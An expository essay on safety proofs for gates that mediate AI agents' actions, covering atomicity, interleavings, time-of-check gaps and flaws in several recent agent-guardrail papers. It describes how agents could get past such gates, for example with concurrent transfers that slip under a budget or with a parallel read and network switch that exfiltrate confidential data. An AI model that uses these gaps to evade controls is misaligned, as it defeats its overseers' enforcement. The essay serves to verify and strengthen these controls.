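# Atomic steps in safety proofs that cover every action an agent could take

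## Proofs that cover every action sequence, and what they count as one step

An agent-agnostic proof shows that a property of a system holds for every sequence of actions an agent could choose, without modeling how the agent chooses. The agent can be a person, a script or a language model with access to a payment system. The technique grew out of work in the 1970s on concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once and nobody can predict the order of their operations. It is useful for AI agents that issue refunds or move money. A developer can use a prompt to tell such an agent to respect a budget, but, as Peng and Wu (2026) point out in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, the prompt doesn't enforce a boundary around the payment. A program that has to approve each payment does enforce one, and a proof about that program can hold however the agent behaves.

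Every safety proof that covers all action sequences depends on what its author chose beforehand to count as a single step. Authors usually treat a check and the effect it permits as one step, with only one action happening at a time. Real systems often take smaller steps, with several actions in progress at once.

### States, runs and invariants

Leslie Lamport's *win and sin* (1990) defines a *state* as an assignment of a value to every variable of the system, and an *action* as a set of pairs of states. The pair (s, t) belongs to an action if carrying out the action in state s can leave the system in state t. An action may pair s with several states t if its result is uncertain, or with none if it cannot happen in s.

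A *transition system* consists of a set of states, some of them marked as initial, and a set of actions. A *run* is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and in which each pair of consecutive states belongs to some action. Each such pair is a *step*. The model has no state between the two ends of a step, so nothing can observe a partly completed step or happen during one.

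A *safety property* rules out some bad event. If a run violates the property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The simplest safety properties, and the only ones needed for now, have the form "condition Q holds in every state of every run". A direct proof would have to examine all runs, of which there are usually infinitely many. The standard proof avoids this with an *invariant*, a condition I on the state that must hold after every step. The author shows three things:

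1. Every initial state satisfies I.
2. For every state s that satisfies I, every action, and every pair (s, t) in that action, the state t satisfies I.
3. Every state that satisfies I also satisfies Q.

It follows that Q holds in every *reachable* state, meaning every state that occurs in some run. The first state of any run satisfies I by condition 1. If sₘ satisfies I, then so does sₘ₊₁ by condition 2, because the pair (sₘ, sₘ₊₁) belongs to some action. By induction, every state in the run satisfies I, and therefore Q by condition 3. This lets us prove a claim about infinitely many sequences by reasoning about single steps.

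The proof keeps I and Q separate because a true safety property often fails condition 2. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and has one action, which adds 2, never reads 7. But the property "the counter is not 7" fails condition 2, because it allows 5 and the action leads from 5 to 7. The stronger property "the counter is even" meets all three conditions. Finding such an I is most of the work in a serious proof. Checking it is often routine by comparison, since an action that changes none of the variables in I cannot make I false.

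### Why the proof needs no model of the agent

The three conditions don't refer to whoever picks the actions. An agent can be described as a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action. The rule may involve chance, learning or malice, and the agent may know the proof. Whatever the rule, each pair of consecutive states in the run it produces is a step allowed by some action, and the induction covers every such run.

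MIT's *Formal Concurrency*, a course handout on proofs about concurrent programs, similarly describes a general model in which the system arbitrarily chooses, at each step, one of the actions that can occur. One agent or ten could make that choice. Lamport notes that the set of possible runs depends only on the states and the combined set of actions. The proof therefore does not depend on how the actions are divided among the agents.

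The price of this generality is that a single bad action ruins the proof. If the list of actions includes "spend any amount", no spending limit satisfies condition 2, however sensible the agent. Something has to narrow the list, and this is the job of the *gate*, the component that allows or refuses each proposed action. The gate performs a *check*: it reads the state and decides. An allowed action then has its *effect*, the change it makes to the world. In Lamport's notation a gated action looks like this:

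b → x := e

The action can occur only in a state where the guard b is true. It evaluates the expression e and sets the variable x to the result, all in one step.

*Complete mediation* is the assumption that every relevant effect passes through the gate. In the induction, it justifies leaving ungated versions of the actions off the list. In their threat model, Peng and Wu treat agents and agent frameworks as untrusted callers, and trust the gate and the services that carry out its decisions. Their guarantee excludes direct database writes, administrative scripts and alternative tools that change the same records, unless the service coordinates them under the same rules. One forgotten maintenance script adds an action to the real system that the proof never examined. Only relevant effects have to pass through the gate, so an agent can write any number of emails without affecting a proof about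 money, as long as no email changes a variable in the invariant.

### A budget of 10 credits

The running example comes from the same paper, which presents MasuGate, a research prototype of a gate for agents that share resources. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit, one from Alice's account and one from Bob's. The rule is to deny a transfer if the team's spending over the past 24 hours plus the requested amount exceeds the limit.

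Peng and Wu contrast this budget rule with a cap on single transfers. A gate can enforce the cap by checking only the request, but to enforce the budget it must also read the running total, which changes with each transfer.

To keep the model small, let it cover a single day, so that no old spending drops out of the 24-hour window. It needs one variable, *spent*, with initial value 9. A proposed transfer of k credits leads to one of two actions:

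- Allow: spent + k ≤ 10 → spent := spent + k
- Refuse: spent + k > 10 → spent := spent

The property to prove is that spent never exceeds 10, and it can serve as its own invariant. It holds initially because spent is 9. For the induction step, take any state with spent ≤ 10 and any proposed transfer of k. If the gate allows the transfer, the guard was true, so spent + k ≤ 10. That sum is the new value of spent, so the new state satisfies the invariant. If the gate refuses, spent doesn't change. Complete mediation ensures that no other action changes spent. So the limit holds in every reachable state.

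In the example, if Alice's transfer comes first, spent rises to 10, and the gate then refuses Bob's request because 10 + 1 > 10. If Bob's comes first, Alice's request fails in the same way. The total stays at 10 even if either agent retries a thousand times, splits its request or waits for the other. The proof does not use the number of agents, the size of the requests or anything about the agents' goals.

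Peng and Wu define correct behaviour by a rule of the same shape. Write S for the state the policy reads, E for the effect and d for the decision. If operation i finds the state Sᵢ, the gate computes dᵢ from Sᵢ, and the next state is

Sᵢ₊₁ = E(Sᵢ, requestᵢ) if dᵢ is "allow", and Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ if dᵢ is "deny".

The decision and the effect both start from Sᵢ. Peng and Wu require a concurrent system to ensure this, and most of their design is for that purpose. In the small proof above, this was true by construction.

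The proof's strength comes from Condition 2, which covers every action, but only those the model defines. The model defines each transfer as a single action that combines its guard (the check) and its assignment (the effect). The agent may choose which transfer comes next, how large it is and how often it recurs. But neither the agent nor the network nor the operating system can act between the check and the effect, because the model has no state between them.

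A gate is an *atomic gate* if its check and effect form one step, and a *split gate* if they are separate steps. The budget proof is about an atomic gate. The plain implementation that Peng and Wu write out makes four calls, and nothing in the code combines them into one step. It reads the total, gets a decision from the policy engine, commits the transfer and adds the amount to the total.

### Interleaving and the grain of atomicity

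When an operation consists of several steps, the steps of other operations can fall between them. An *interleaving* is an order in which the steps of several concurrent activities occur. MIT's handout illustrates this with two threads (independent sequences of instructions) that each execute x := x + 1. If x starts at 0 and each assignment is one step, there are two interleavings, and x ends at 2 in both. If each assignment is instead split into a step that computes x + 1 and a step that stores the result, the four steps can occur in six orders that preserve each thread's own order. In two of them, one thread finishes before the other begins, and x ends at 2. In the other four, both threads compute their result while x is still 0, so both store 1 and one increment is lost. For the same program text, then, "x always ends at 2" is a theorem in the first model and false in the second.

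The *grain of atomicity*, or *grain*, is the choice of which operations the model treats as single steps. Authors have a strong incentive to choose a coarse grain because it leaves fewer interleavings to consider. Two activities have two interleavings if each takes one step, but 184,756 if each takes ten. The MIT handout recommends making atomic actions as big as possible where the environment imposes no constraint, because big ones are easier to reason about, but adds that they are often too hard or too expensive to build. On a multiprocessor with shared memory, typically only individual machine instructions are atomic, and a disk writes only one block atomically.

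Spec, the specification language used in the handout, makes explicit what counts as one step. An assignment counts as two steps by default, and a procedure call takes at least four. Double angle brackets around a passage make it a single step. Spec evaluates any expression in one step, since otherwise "reasoning about expressions would be a mess". An author who wants to model a language without that guarantee has to split the expression by hand, using temporary variables. Although the brackets are easy to write, it can be hard to make a running system behave as if they were there.

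### Lamport's case for leaving the grain open

If a proof is only as good as its choice of what counts as one step, one response is to prove the property without making that choice. Lamport pursued this for more than a decade, mostly with one example, his bakery algorithm. Each process has a *critical section*, a passage of code, and the algorithm keeps two processes from being in theirs at the same time. A process trying to enter takes a number one higher than the highest it reads, and the lowest number goes first, as with customers in a bakery. The number 0 means that a process is not waiting.

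These numbers can grow without limit, so a computer may have to store one of them in several pieces of memory. In *A New Approach to Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1979), Lamport refuses to treat reading or writing a number as a single step because that would "sweep a significant implementation problem under the rug". He also rejects spelling out the smaller steps, because any particular list would overspecify the algorithm and the proof would not cover other valid ways of building it.

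Lamport (1983), in *Reasoning About Nonatomic Operations*, gives a stronger reason. Writing an operation as explicit atomic steps changes the program "by disallowing certain forms of behavior", and one of those may contain the error. The bakery algorithm was supposed to work even if processes read and write numbers one bit at a time, so a process reading a number while it was being changed from 0 to 100 might see 36 or 100,000. The informal proof was convincing but wrong, because it assumed that a process always picks a positive number. A process that read −1 while another process was writing would pick 1 + (−1) = 0, which means "not waiting". Lamport found this only while writing a formal proof. He had earlier tried a deliberately general translation, in which each assignment first set the variable to an indeterminate value and then to its final one, but that translation also excluded the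 error.

A second, more ordinary gap can arise when a programmer implements "one more than the highest number" by finding the process with the highest number and then reading that process's number again. Lamport remarks that this would be fine in a sequential program, but here the process can finish and reset its number to 0 between the scan and the second read. The process choosing a number then takes 1 and can enter its critical section while a process with a higher number is still inside. Lamport's own earlier rigorous proof of the algorithm, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), had missed both gaps. The method required explicit atomic steps, and the steps he wrote down happened to describe only implementations in which neither problem arises. The same paper contains a proof about a message buffer that begins by stating that reading and setting two named variables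 are indivisible operations, so a reader knows what to check in an implementation.

All this concerns one algorithm, though a widely studied one, and the alternative has its own drawbacks. Lamport's 1990 open-grain proof takes several pages of small steps and still needs assumptions about which variables an operation may touch. He leaves open whether the method is useful in practice. Some properties also do not hold at every grain. The budget limit, for example, fails when two transfers overlap. For such a property, someone has to choose a grain and justify it, either by building the system to match or by using a reduction theorem. *Pretending Atomicity*, by Lamport and Schneider, proves one such theorem for combining several small actions into a large one.

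This assumption is easy to overlook even in a careful proof. Lamport observes in *The Mutual Exclusion Problem Part I* that almost all formal models of concurrency presuppose atomic operations that exclude one another. In *How to Make a Correct Multiprocess Program Execute Correctly on a Multiprocessor*, he writes that when a formalism has an assumption built in, it is difficult to discover from a proof where the assumption is needed. The budget proof is short enough to find the place by hand. The guard ensures that spent + k ≤ 10, and the effect sets the new total to spent + k. The proof combines these two facts by treating "spent" as the same number in both, which is valid only if the gate reads the total and the effect adds to it in the same state. This condition is never stated in the proof, but is built in by writing the transfer as a single pair (s, t).

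## How to find the step size a published proof assumes

In the budget proof, the assumption about timing sits in a single pair of states, (s, t). A published proof can have thirty pages of definitions, and there the same assumption may sit in the type of a function, in one rule of a notation, or in half a sentence in the middle of an induction. The abstract is a poor place to look for it, and often so is the theorem. It helps to read the whole model first, appendices included, and then to ask seven questions in this order:

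1. What is one arrow in the model? Authors usually write a step as an arrow from one state to the next, or as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a state. List everything the real system does during that arrow.
2. Which state does the check read, and when? It may read the live state, an earlier copy, or a record of outside facts that someone entered last week.
3. Where is the *commit point*, the last moment at which the gate can still withhold the effect? A check that comes later cannot prevent anything.
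4. Who else may change the state, and at which moments? *Interference* is any change that something else makes between a check and its effect. The agent's own other actions count.
5. Can a second action start before the first ends?
6. What happens while a person is deciding? A review can last for hours, and the model may still show it as one arrow.
7. Is time discrete? If the clock moves only when a step occurs, no deadline can pass between steps.

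### Three theorems and their models

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents Agentic Redux, an architecture for groups of language-model agents, and applies it to medical billing and the disclosure of security vulnerabilities. Each agent sees only its own part of the state and can only propose actions. A *meta-agent*, which is a fixed procedure, not a language model, computes the state a proposal would produce and tests every invariant on it. It then commits the new state, rejects the proposal or passes it to a person. The paper's opening example is a budget of $100,000 with one agent that may spend $45,000 and another that may spend $60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if each agent acts on its own view, they could spend $105,000 in total.

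The main theorem rules this out. It holds for every problem domain of the required form, every program that drives the system, every starting state that satisfies the invariants, and every *oracle trace*. An oracle trace lists everything the model leaves undetermined, such as language model replies, clock readings and the order in which agents take turns. Since the theorem covers all traces, it covers malicious agents and any order of turns.

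*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as the attacker. The agent has to write each action in a fixed format. Ordinary code turns the action into a logical formula, and a solver tests whether the formula is consistent with the current state and a list of safety axioms. The guardrail blocks the action if it is not. According to the theorem, every state along any finite sequence of actions satisfies the axioms. The proof is by induction over the sequence, much like the one for the budget. The worked example limits transfers to 500 a day.

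*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects only a table of trusted facts that an agent builds up while it works. Each tool has a contract. ToolGate runs a tool only if the table meets the contract's precondition, and adds the result to the table only if the result meets the postcondition. By induction over tool steps, the table then changes only through verified results.

### What happens during one arrow

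Wu and colleagues define a function δ that takes a state and an action and returns exactly one next state, so everything between the solver's verdict and the completed transfer happens within a single transition. The proof relies on this when it requires that, once the solver has accepted an action, the real execution ends in the state the solver examined. To justify that requirement, Wu and colleagues cite their first assumption, "Structured Intent Fidelity", and write that execution mirrors the verified logic "without executing unmodeled side-effects". But when they introduce the assumption, they discuss only the translation of natural language into formal terms. Only the proof shows that the assumption also makes the check and the effect one step.

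The function also rules out uncertain results, and the solver's test depends on that. A solver accepts a formula if at least one assignment of values makes it true. If an action has only one possible outcome, this is the same as testing that outcome. But if a transfer may incur a fee that the formula doesn't specify, the solver could accept the transfer because it is safe with a fee of zero, even though the bank could charge a fee that breaks the limit.

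Agentic Redux has two arrows for each proposal. *Coordinate* picks an agent, gives it the current slice of the state and waits for its answer. *Adjudicate* performs the check and commits the result. A call to a language model may take a minute, and in the formal model nothing else happens during that minute.

The proof of the invariants doesn't depend on this restriction. *Adjudicate* reads the global state when it runs, so it tests a proposal against the current state even if the agent relied on old information. An implementation could let ten agents think at the same time and keep the guarantee, as long as each adjudication is atomic. The atomic step only needs to cover the second arrow, which is computing the new state, testing the invariants and writing the state. This involves no calls to models or tools, so a single process can probably do it without interruption. Two copies of the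 meta-agent that share a database would need some further mechanism to keep the step atomic.

An example from Sterling's billing domain shows why a fresh read matters. Arizona's public health insurance covers up to three definitive drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one every seven days for a patient with a recent positive result. A patient in the first tier has a definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a screening test detects opioids, which moves him to the second tier, and the clinic orders another definitive test the same day. A biller who still has the old tier on the screen would approve it. The meta-agent reads the tier and the test history together, so it refuses the order, provided someone has recorded the screening result.

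In ToolGate, the arrow from one trusted state to the next contains a loop. ToolGate checks a candidate tool's precondition, generates the parameters, runs the tool and checks the postcondition. If the postcondition fails, it discards the result, leaves the table unchanged and tries the next candidate within the same step. It retrieves ten candidates by default, so one arrow can contain several completed tool calls, of which the table reflects at most one.

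### Where the effect becomes final

ToolGate has two commit points. It commits to the outside world when the tool runs, and to the table later, after the postcondition check, when it stores or discards the result. In Liu and colleagues' example, a weather service reports 72 degrees and sunshine but omits the humidity. The contract requires all three, so ToolGate discards the answer and queries a second service. Discarding the answer does no harm because a weather query changes nothing in the outside world.

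Suppose instead that a payment service completes a transfer but returns a receipt with one field missing. ToolGate would discard the receipt and could pay again through the next tool, and the table would show no payment until the second one succeeded. The theorem would still hold because the table changed only through a verified result, but it wouldn't establish how much money had left the account.

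Liu and colleagues report how often a tool runs without its result being recorded in the table. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks on real tool servers, preconditions stopped 17.6% of all requested tool calls before execution, and postconditions rejected another 11.8% after the tool had run. Roughly half of the postcondition rejections (6.3 percentage points) were for empty results, which suggests searches and lookups, where a failed call wastes only time. But the benchmark also includes repository management, and Liu and colleagues don't break the rejections down by type of task. Postconditions also contributed more to task success. With GPT-5.2, average success fell by 10.8 points without postconditions and by 4.5 without preconditions. ToolGate's step is a sensible choice for tools that only read, but for tools that write, the precondition should include everything that has to hold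 before the effect.

Agentic Redux models an effect as a change to a record. A coverage decision in a billing system is little more than such a change. In vulnerability disclosure, however, an agent publishes the details once the meta-agent has cleared them, and publication happens outside the record. The proof treats the change to the record and the publication as a single step.

### Who else can change the facts

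In the basic version of Agentic Redux, only the meta-agent can change the state. Sterling proves this property, called complete mediation, from the rules of the notation. But several of the disclosure rules depend on facts the meta-agent does not control: whether the maintainer has released a patch, which number an outside authority has assigned to the vulnerability, and whether the public already knows about it. Agents observe and record these facts, and the invariants are checked against that record at the moment of adjudication.

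Sterling states that the surrounding software is responsible for faithful recording, which the proof does not cover. If a maintainer withdraws a faulty patch an hour before publication and no agent has noticed, the record still satisfies the rule "no disclosure before a patch", but the vulnerability becomes public with no patch available.

Wu and colleagues assume that the language model can neither read nor write the axioms and state variables inside the monitor, and that the agent can act on its environment only through the monitor. These assumptions restrict the agent, but not a coworker who makes a transfer from the same account or a bank that collects a standing order. In the worked example, only the agent's own transfers change the running total. That is reasonable if the limit applies to this agent alone, but if it applies to the whole account, the proof does not cover all the actions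 that count toward it.

ToolGate's notation shows its assumption on this point. Liu and colleagues write a tool's result as Exec(t, S), a function of the tool t and the trusted state S, and call the executor "ideal". A function always gives the same result for the same inputs, but a share price or a list of open seats can change while the trusted state stays the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their limitations: their largely static test environment may miss network delays, rate limits and "fluctuating data states".

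### Whether a second action can start before the first ends

Agentic Redux is the clearest of the three about its step size. Sterling sets it in the definition of the coordination protocol, where "at most one (r, a) pair is in flight". Here r is the agent's role and a is its action, so the meta-agent never has more than one proposal to consider at a time. When two agents act at the same moment, the oracle trace puts their actions in some order.

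Sterling concludes that a theorem about all oracle traces covers "all possible concurrent schedules". This is correct if a schedule is an order of whole steps, but the theorem leaves out schedules in which two adjudications overlap, like the split increments in the MIT handout. For example, the meta-agent could test the $45,000 purchase and then begin testing the $60,000 purchase before recording the first. This can happen only if the implementation lets adjudications overlap, and an agent cannot cause it through its choice of proposals.

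Sterling names the discipline "strict serialisation" in the appendix, so readers who get that far can see the assumption. Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix over many rounds of prompting and correction, which is a good reason to check the definitions line by line. Sterling also announces a parallel variant in which results have to be merged and a merge can fail. The present theorem does not cover that variant without a new argument.

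Wu and colleagues write that every action of the agent must be "strictly serialized" into their protocol. This appears to mean that the agent encodes its action in the required format, since elsewhere they speak of serializing intentions into typed payloads. In database research, by contrast, a serialized execution is one in which transactions run one at a time. The paper's one-at-a-time assumption comes from the form of a run, s₀, j₁, s₁, j₂, s₂ and so on, where each action j starts from the state that the previous one left.

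Their experiments take the same form. The attacker splits a large payment into small ones and submits them in turn, or tries to change the limit. The solver-based gate classified every run correctly for the five language models that produced valid runs, while a rule checker without memory reached only 50% accuracy for four of them. This is good evidence that the gate keeps track of a running total, but the attacks they describe include no overlapping requests, so the results don't show how the gate handles those. If two transfers of 300 reach the solver while the recorded total is still 0, both pass, and 600 leaves the account.

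Wu and colleagues suggest that their system is feasible in "high-concurrency production environments" because the solver takes only 0.44 milliseconds on average. A fast solver helps throughput, but safety depends on the whole interval from when the gate reads the total to when the new total is in place. That interval includes the transfer itself, which may take far longer than the solver.

A single agent can cause the same problem. In a second experiment, an agent is allowed to read a confidential database only from an internal network. Reading it marks the session as tainted, and a tainted session may not switch to the public internet. Over twelve rounds, with one request per round, a model called Kimi k2.5 obtained the data but found no way to get it onto the public internet. Some agent frameworks let a model issue several tool calls at once, so an agent could submit the read and the switch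 together. If both requests are checked while the session is untainted and on the internal network, both pass, and the session ends up on the public internet with the confidential data.

Three other 2026 papers handle the question in different ways. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* suspends execution while the gate intercepts an action, evaluates it and commits it. Readers need to find out how much any such cycle suspends, because pausing the agent that made the request does not pause other agents or the outside world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* runs tools one after another but checks their proofs in parallel. Parallel checking is generally harmless for a proof about fixed inputs, such as the text of a request, but a proof about the current balance is useful only if the balance stays the same until the tool runs. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* proves its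 property for one evaluation and argues only informally that it extends to concurrent ones. A system that evaluates many actions at once can therefore cite the theorem for each individual evaluation, but needs its own proof for the combination.

### What happens while a person decides

In Sterling's extended system, some invariants send a proposal to a *counselor* instead of rejecting it outright. The counselor is a person with authority over the system, such as the supervising doctor. The proof assumes that "all activity stops until the counselor makes a decision", so that the decision is based on the current state. Each rule for proposing or adjudicating has an extra condition, s.queue = [], so it can apply only while no proposal is waiting for review. The proof therefore treats a review as a single step, even if it lasts all afternoon. Sterling also proves that the queue never holds more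 than one item, which follows directly from the halt.

The halt protects the record of the agents' actions as well as the counselor's view of the facts. In the formal rule, the counselor's decision replaces the old state with a complete new one. If an implementation let the agents carry on during the review, the counselor's commit would erase everything they had done in the meantime, just as one increment is lost in the MIT example. The new state could satisfy every invariant and still show the wrong amount of money left.

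Sterling calls the halt "a strong requirement" and defends it on the grounds that in billing, everyone waits for the doctor anyway, and in vulnerability disclosure, work on a report pauses until the expert has decided. This defence is convincing for a single patient but weaker for disclosure, where some invariants span many reports. One caps the number of reports a maintainer may receive within a period, and another requires that no two vulnerabilities share an identification number. If only the report under review pauses, other reports can use up the maintainer's quota while the expert is still reading. If all reports pause, one difficult decision holds up every other disclosure, and Sterling has potentially thousands of vulnerabilities in mind. Anyone relying on the theorem has to find out which of these the software does. Many approval systems do neither and let the request wait while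 everything else continues, which is a separate problem.

The extended theorem also requires that every state a counselor commits satisfy the invariants. The counselor is free to break them, but the log records the result of each invariant on the committed state, so an auditor can find the violation afterwards.

### Whether time passes between steps

In all three models, time is a count of steps. Agentic Redux attaches a timestamp to each action, and a domain author can write the timestamp into the new state and have an invariant compare it with a deadline. This works for rules about actions, such as "no disclosure before the embargo ends", but not for a rule like "no session stays open for more than an hour". If a session is open and nobody proposes an action for two hours, the state doesn't change, so the invariant still holds in the model.

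Wu and colleagues use a daily transfer limit, but their worked example covers only one day. The running total starts at 0 and can only grow, and the argument against split payments relies on this. A real system has to reset the total to 0 every day. The proof does not cover this reset action, which also raises the question of which day's total should include a transfer that the gate checks at 23:59 and the bank executes at 00:01. The budget model in the previous section was also limited to a single day.

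Facts in ToolGate's table have a name, a value and a type, but no age, so a temperature that ToolGate verified in the first step is still trusted in the twentieth. This hardly matters in a short question-and-answer session, but an agent that runs for a week would need a rule for when facts expire.

### False theorems and true theorems about coarser systems

Several of the failures above would be serious, but none of them refutes a theorem. You can check this by trying to write each failure as a run of the model. For the two transfers of 300, the run would have to include a state in which the solver has accepted the first transfer and the total is still 0. Wu and colleagues' model has no such state, so the failure doesn't contradict their theorem. The two overlapping purchases in Agentic Redux can't be written as a run of its model either. The double payment in ToolGate can, but the theorem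 concerns only the table, and the table is correct. In each case, the theorem is true of a system that is coarser or narrower than the one someone might deploy.

A theorem is false when the model contains a run that breaks it. For example, the rules in Agentic Redux allow a counselor to commit any state, so a single step would refute the original theorem if it were stated unchanged for the extended system. Sterling saw this and added a condition on counselors.

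If the theorem is false, it needs a stronger invariant, a further condition or a shorter list of actions. If it is true but describes a coarser system than the real one, the proof can stay as it is, but someone has to make the real system behave as if its small steps were the model's large ones, or prove that it already does. Sometimes correcting the description is enough. "All orders of whole adjudications" accurately describes what Sterling proves, while "all possible concurrent schedules" could lead readers to expect more.

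The table below has a separate row for human review in Agentic Redux, because its step is so much larger.

| Proof | What it quantifies over | One step | Is the assumption stated? | What would break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Redux, Sterling | All oracle traces, including all agent replies and all orders of turns | Compute the new state, test the invariants, commit | Yes, in the definitions of the appendix | Overlapping adjudications; outside facts that change after an agent has recorded them |
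| Agentic Redux with human review, Sterling | The same, if every counselor's commit satisfies the invariants | The counselor's whole decision, with everything else at a halt | Yes, in the main text and as a condition on the rules | Agents that go on working during the review |
| Provably Secure Agent Guardrail, Wu and colleagues | All finite sequences of actions by a hostile model | Solver check and execution together | Partly: the proof invokes it under an assumption about translation | Two checks that read the same running total; changes by anyone other than the agent |
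| ToolGate, Liu and colleagues | Sequences of tool steps | Precondition, tool call, postcondition and update, with retries | Partly: the algorithm shows the order, and the executor is "ideal" | For the table, outside facts that change; for the world, any tool with lasting effects whose result fails the postcondition |

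## When the state changes between the check and the effect

A gate that applies the right rule to the live state and handles one action at a time can still let a bad action through if its check and its effect are separate steps. Even with only one action, a single change from outside the system between those steps may alter the facts that the check relied on.

In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) define a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw as one in which a program checks a characteristic of an object and then acts as if the characteristic still holds when it doesn't. They trace the flaw to two security research projects that published their findings in 1976 and 1978 and classed it among timing and synchronization flaws. It is now usually abbreviated TOCTOU, and the *TOCTOU gap* is the interval in which the facts behind a decision can change before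 the effect happens.

In the textbook Unix example, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two calls, an attacker can make the name refer to another file, so the program opens a file it never checked. In 2004, Dean and Hu showed that no portable, deterministic method avoids this with those two calls alone. The flaw can also do damage without an attacker. In October 2025, an automated system at Amazon Web Services applied outdated plans for the network addresses of a database service. The service lost its addresses, and a major outage followed.

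### A gate with a state in the middle

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, turns the flaw into a theorem about gates for autonomous agents. His model is a transition system with two kinds of action. The gate governs *agent actions* but has no control over *environment actions*, which stand for everything else that can change the state. Three functions describe the gate and its task:

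- Adm(s, a) is true if action a is acceptable in state s. Fernandez then calls the action *admissible*.
- D(s, a) is the gate's decision: allow, refuse, or escalate to a supervisor (whose approval needs the same protection against late changes).
- T(s, a) is the state that results from carrying out a in s.

A system *preserves admissibility* if, in every run, each agent action is admissible in the state at the moment it takes effect. Fernandez also requires D to agree with Adm, meaning that unless the gate escalates, it allows an action exactly when the action is admissible in the state the gate reads. This rules out bad policies as a cause of failure.

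An atomic gate that allows a goes straight from s to T(s, a). A split gate takes a longer route:

s → check(a) → s_D → e₁ → … → e_k → s* → effect(a) → T(s*, a)

Here s_D is the old state plus a record of the decision, and e₁ to e_k are zero or more environment actions. The effect follows whenever the recorded decision is "allow". Fernandez points out that both gates compute the same functions, D and T. They differ only in that the split gate has the state s_D, in which the environment can act.

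He assumes a worst case in which environment actions may occur at any point between the check and the effect, and the gate can't prevent, delay or reorder them. The gate also sees only the current state and can't predict later changes.

His main example is an agent that wants to write to a file. Writing is admissible if nobody has locked the file and the agent has some of its quota left. The failure takes three steps:

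1. The file is unlocked and the agent has quota left. The gate checks the request and records "allow".
2. Another program locks the file.
3. The recorded decision is still "allow", so the agent writes to a locked file.

With an atomic gate, the lock can only come before or after the whole write. If it comes first, the gate refuses the write. If it comes afterwards, the file was unlocked when the agent wrote to it.

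The gate's decision was correct for the state it read, so a more sophisticated policy would not have helped. A live registry of locks would not have helped either, because the gate has to read the registry before the write, and another program can lock the file in between.

A second check just before the write is also a separate step, so the other program can still lock the file after it. Each additional check shortens the interval between the last reading and the effect but does not remove it. A second check works if the facts cannot change between it and the write. *Proving Correctness of Highly-Concurrent Linearisable Objects* (Vafeiadis, Herlihy and colleagues, 2006) describes programs that search a shared list without locking it, lock the item they find, and only then check that it is the right one and change it. The check is reliable because the program already holds the lock.

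### Testing the theorem

Fernandez's theorem covers any split gate and any atomic gate with the same states, actions and rules. It claims that the split gate has a run in which an inadmissible action takes effect, and that the atomic gate has none. To exclude systems in which nothing can go wrong, he adds a non-triviality assumption in two parts:

- (i) There are a state s and an action a such that Adm(s, a) is true and D(s, a) is "allow".
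- (ii) There are a state s, an action a and an environment action e such that e leads from s to a state s*, and Adm(s*, a) is false.

Each part has its own "there are", so the state and action in (ii) may differ from those in (i). The proof combines s and a from (i) with e and s* from (ii) without showing that s and a are the same in both. If they differ, the three-step failure can't be constructed, since the gate may have refused the action in (ii) from the start.

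A small counterexample shows that the theorem is false as written. An agent has two actions: it can read a public notice, which is always admissible, or delete an archive, which is never admissible. The only environment action is a clock tick. Reading satisfies (i). Deleting satisfies (ii) because it is still inadmissible after a tick. The gate is split, and the clock may tick between any check and its effect. But the gate allows only reading, so no inadmissible action ever takes effect.

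Fernandez might reply that this system is trivial, since he has in mind systems in which admissibility depends on the state, but a variant of the file example answers that. In this variant there is no quota, and other programs can unlock the file or add a line to a log, but can never lock the file. Part (i) holds when the file is unlocked. Part (ii) holds when the file is locked and a program adds a line to the log, because the file is still locked afterwards. There is only one agent action, and whether it is admissible depends on the state. Yet the split gate never fails, because a file that was unlocked at the check is still unlocked at the write. So both parts must share the same state as well as the same action.

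The repaired assumption reads:

*There are a reachable state s, an agent action a and an environment action e such that Adm(s, a) is true, D(s, a) is "allow", e leads from s to s\*, and Adm(s\*, a) is false.*

With this change, Fernandez's proof works. The word "reachable" is unnecessary in his model because a run can begin in any state. If the initial states were fixed, the word would be necessary, since the dangerous combination might exist only in states that no run visits.

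The original file example satisfies the repaired assumption, and so do the cases he describes in which an administrator revokes a user's role or a concurrent request uses up a quota. The repair matters when someone applies the theorem to a new system, because the critic then has to name a state, an action and an outside change that together produce the failure, not just observe that the gate is split.

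The claim at the end of the proof is also too strong. Fernandez says that any mechanism that prevents the failure must either keep environment actions out of the gap or repeat the check in the same step as the effect, and that both amount to an atomic gate. The system in which other programs can only unlock the file does neither, but it still prevents the failure because nothing the environment can do in the gap causes harm.

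Fernandez then classifies eight existing systems. He classes role-based access control, the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar, and Amazon's access management service as split, because each makes a decision that another component then carries out. He doesn't call them defective, and he notes that a policy engine can supply the decision inside a larger atomic step. He labels Kubernetes, which manages software across clusters of machines, "partially atomic" because its check is closely tied to the object being created but not to quotas that several objects share.

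He classes only one system as fully atomic, the Agent Control Protocol, which he develops himself. He argues that it qualifies because each action needs a single-use token, which the protocol issues and consumes in one operation on its own ledger. This protects conditions that the ledger records, but doesn't by itself protect a condition on a file or bank balance stored elsewhere. For those, an independent reviewer would need to check how the services that hold them use the token.

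### When a split gate is sound

The file that nobody can lock is a special case of a general rule. A condition is *stable* if no possible interference can make it false once it is true. For a fixed action a, write P(s) for Adm(s, a). Then P is stable if, for every change from s to s′ that the environment can make,

P(s) implies P(s′).

If P is stable, a split gate is sound for the action a. The proof takes two lines:

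1. The gate allowed a in s, so P(s) is true.
2. Every change between s and s* preserves P, so P(s*) is true when the effect happens.

This argument applies to a gap of any length between the check and the effect, because a stable condition still holds after a month and an unstable one can fail within a millisecond.

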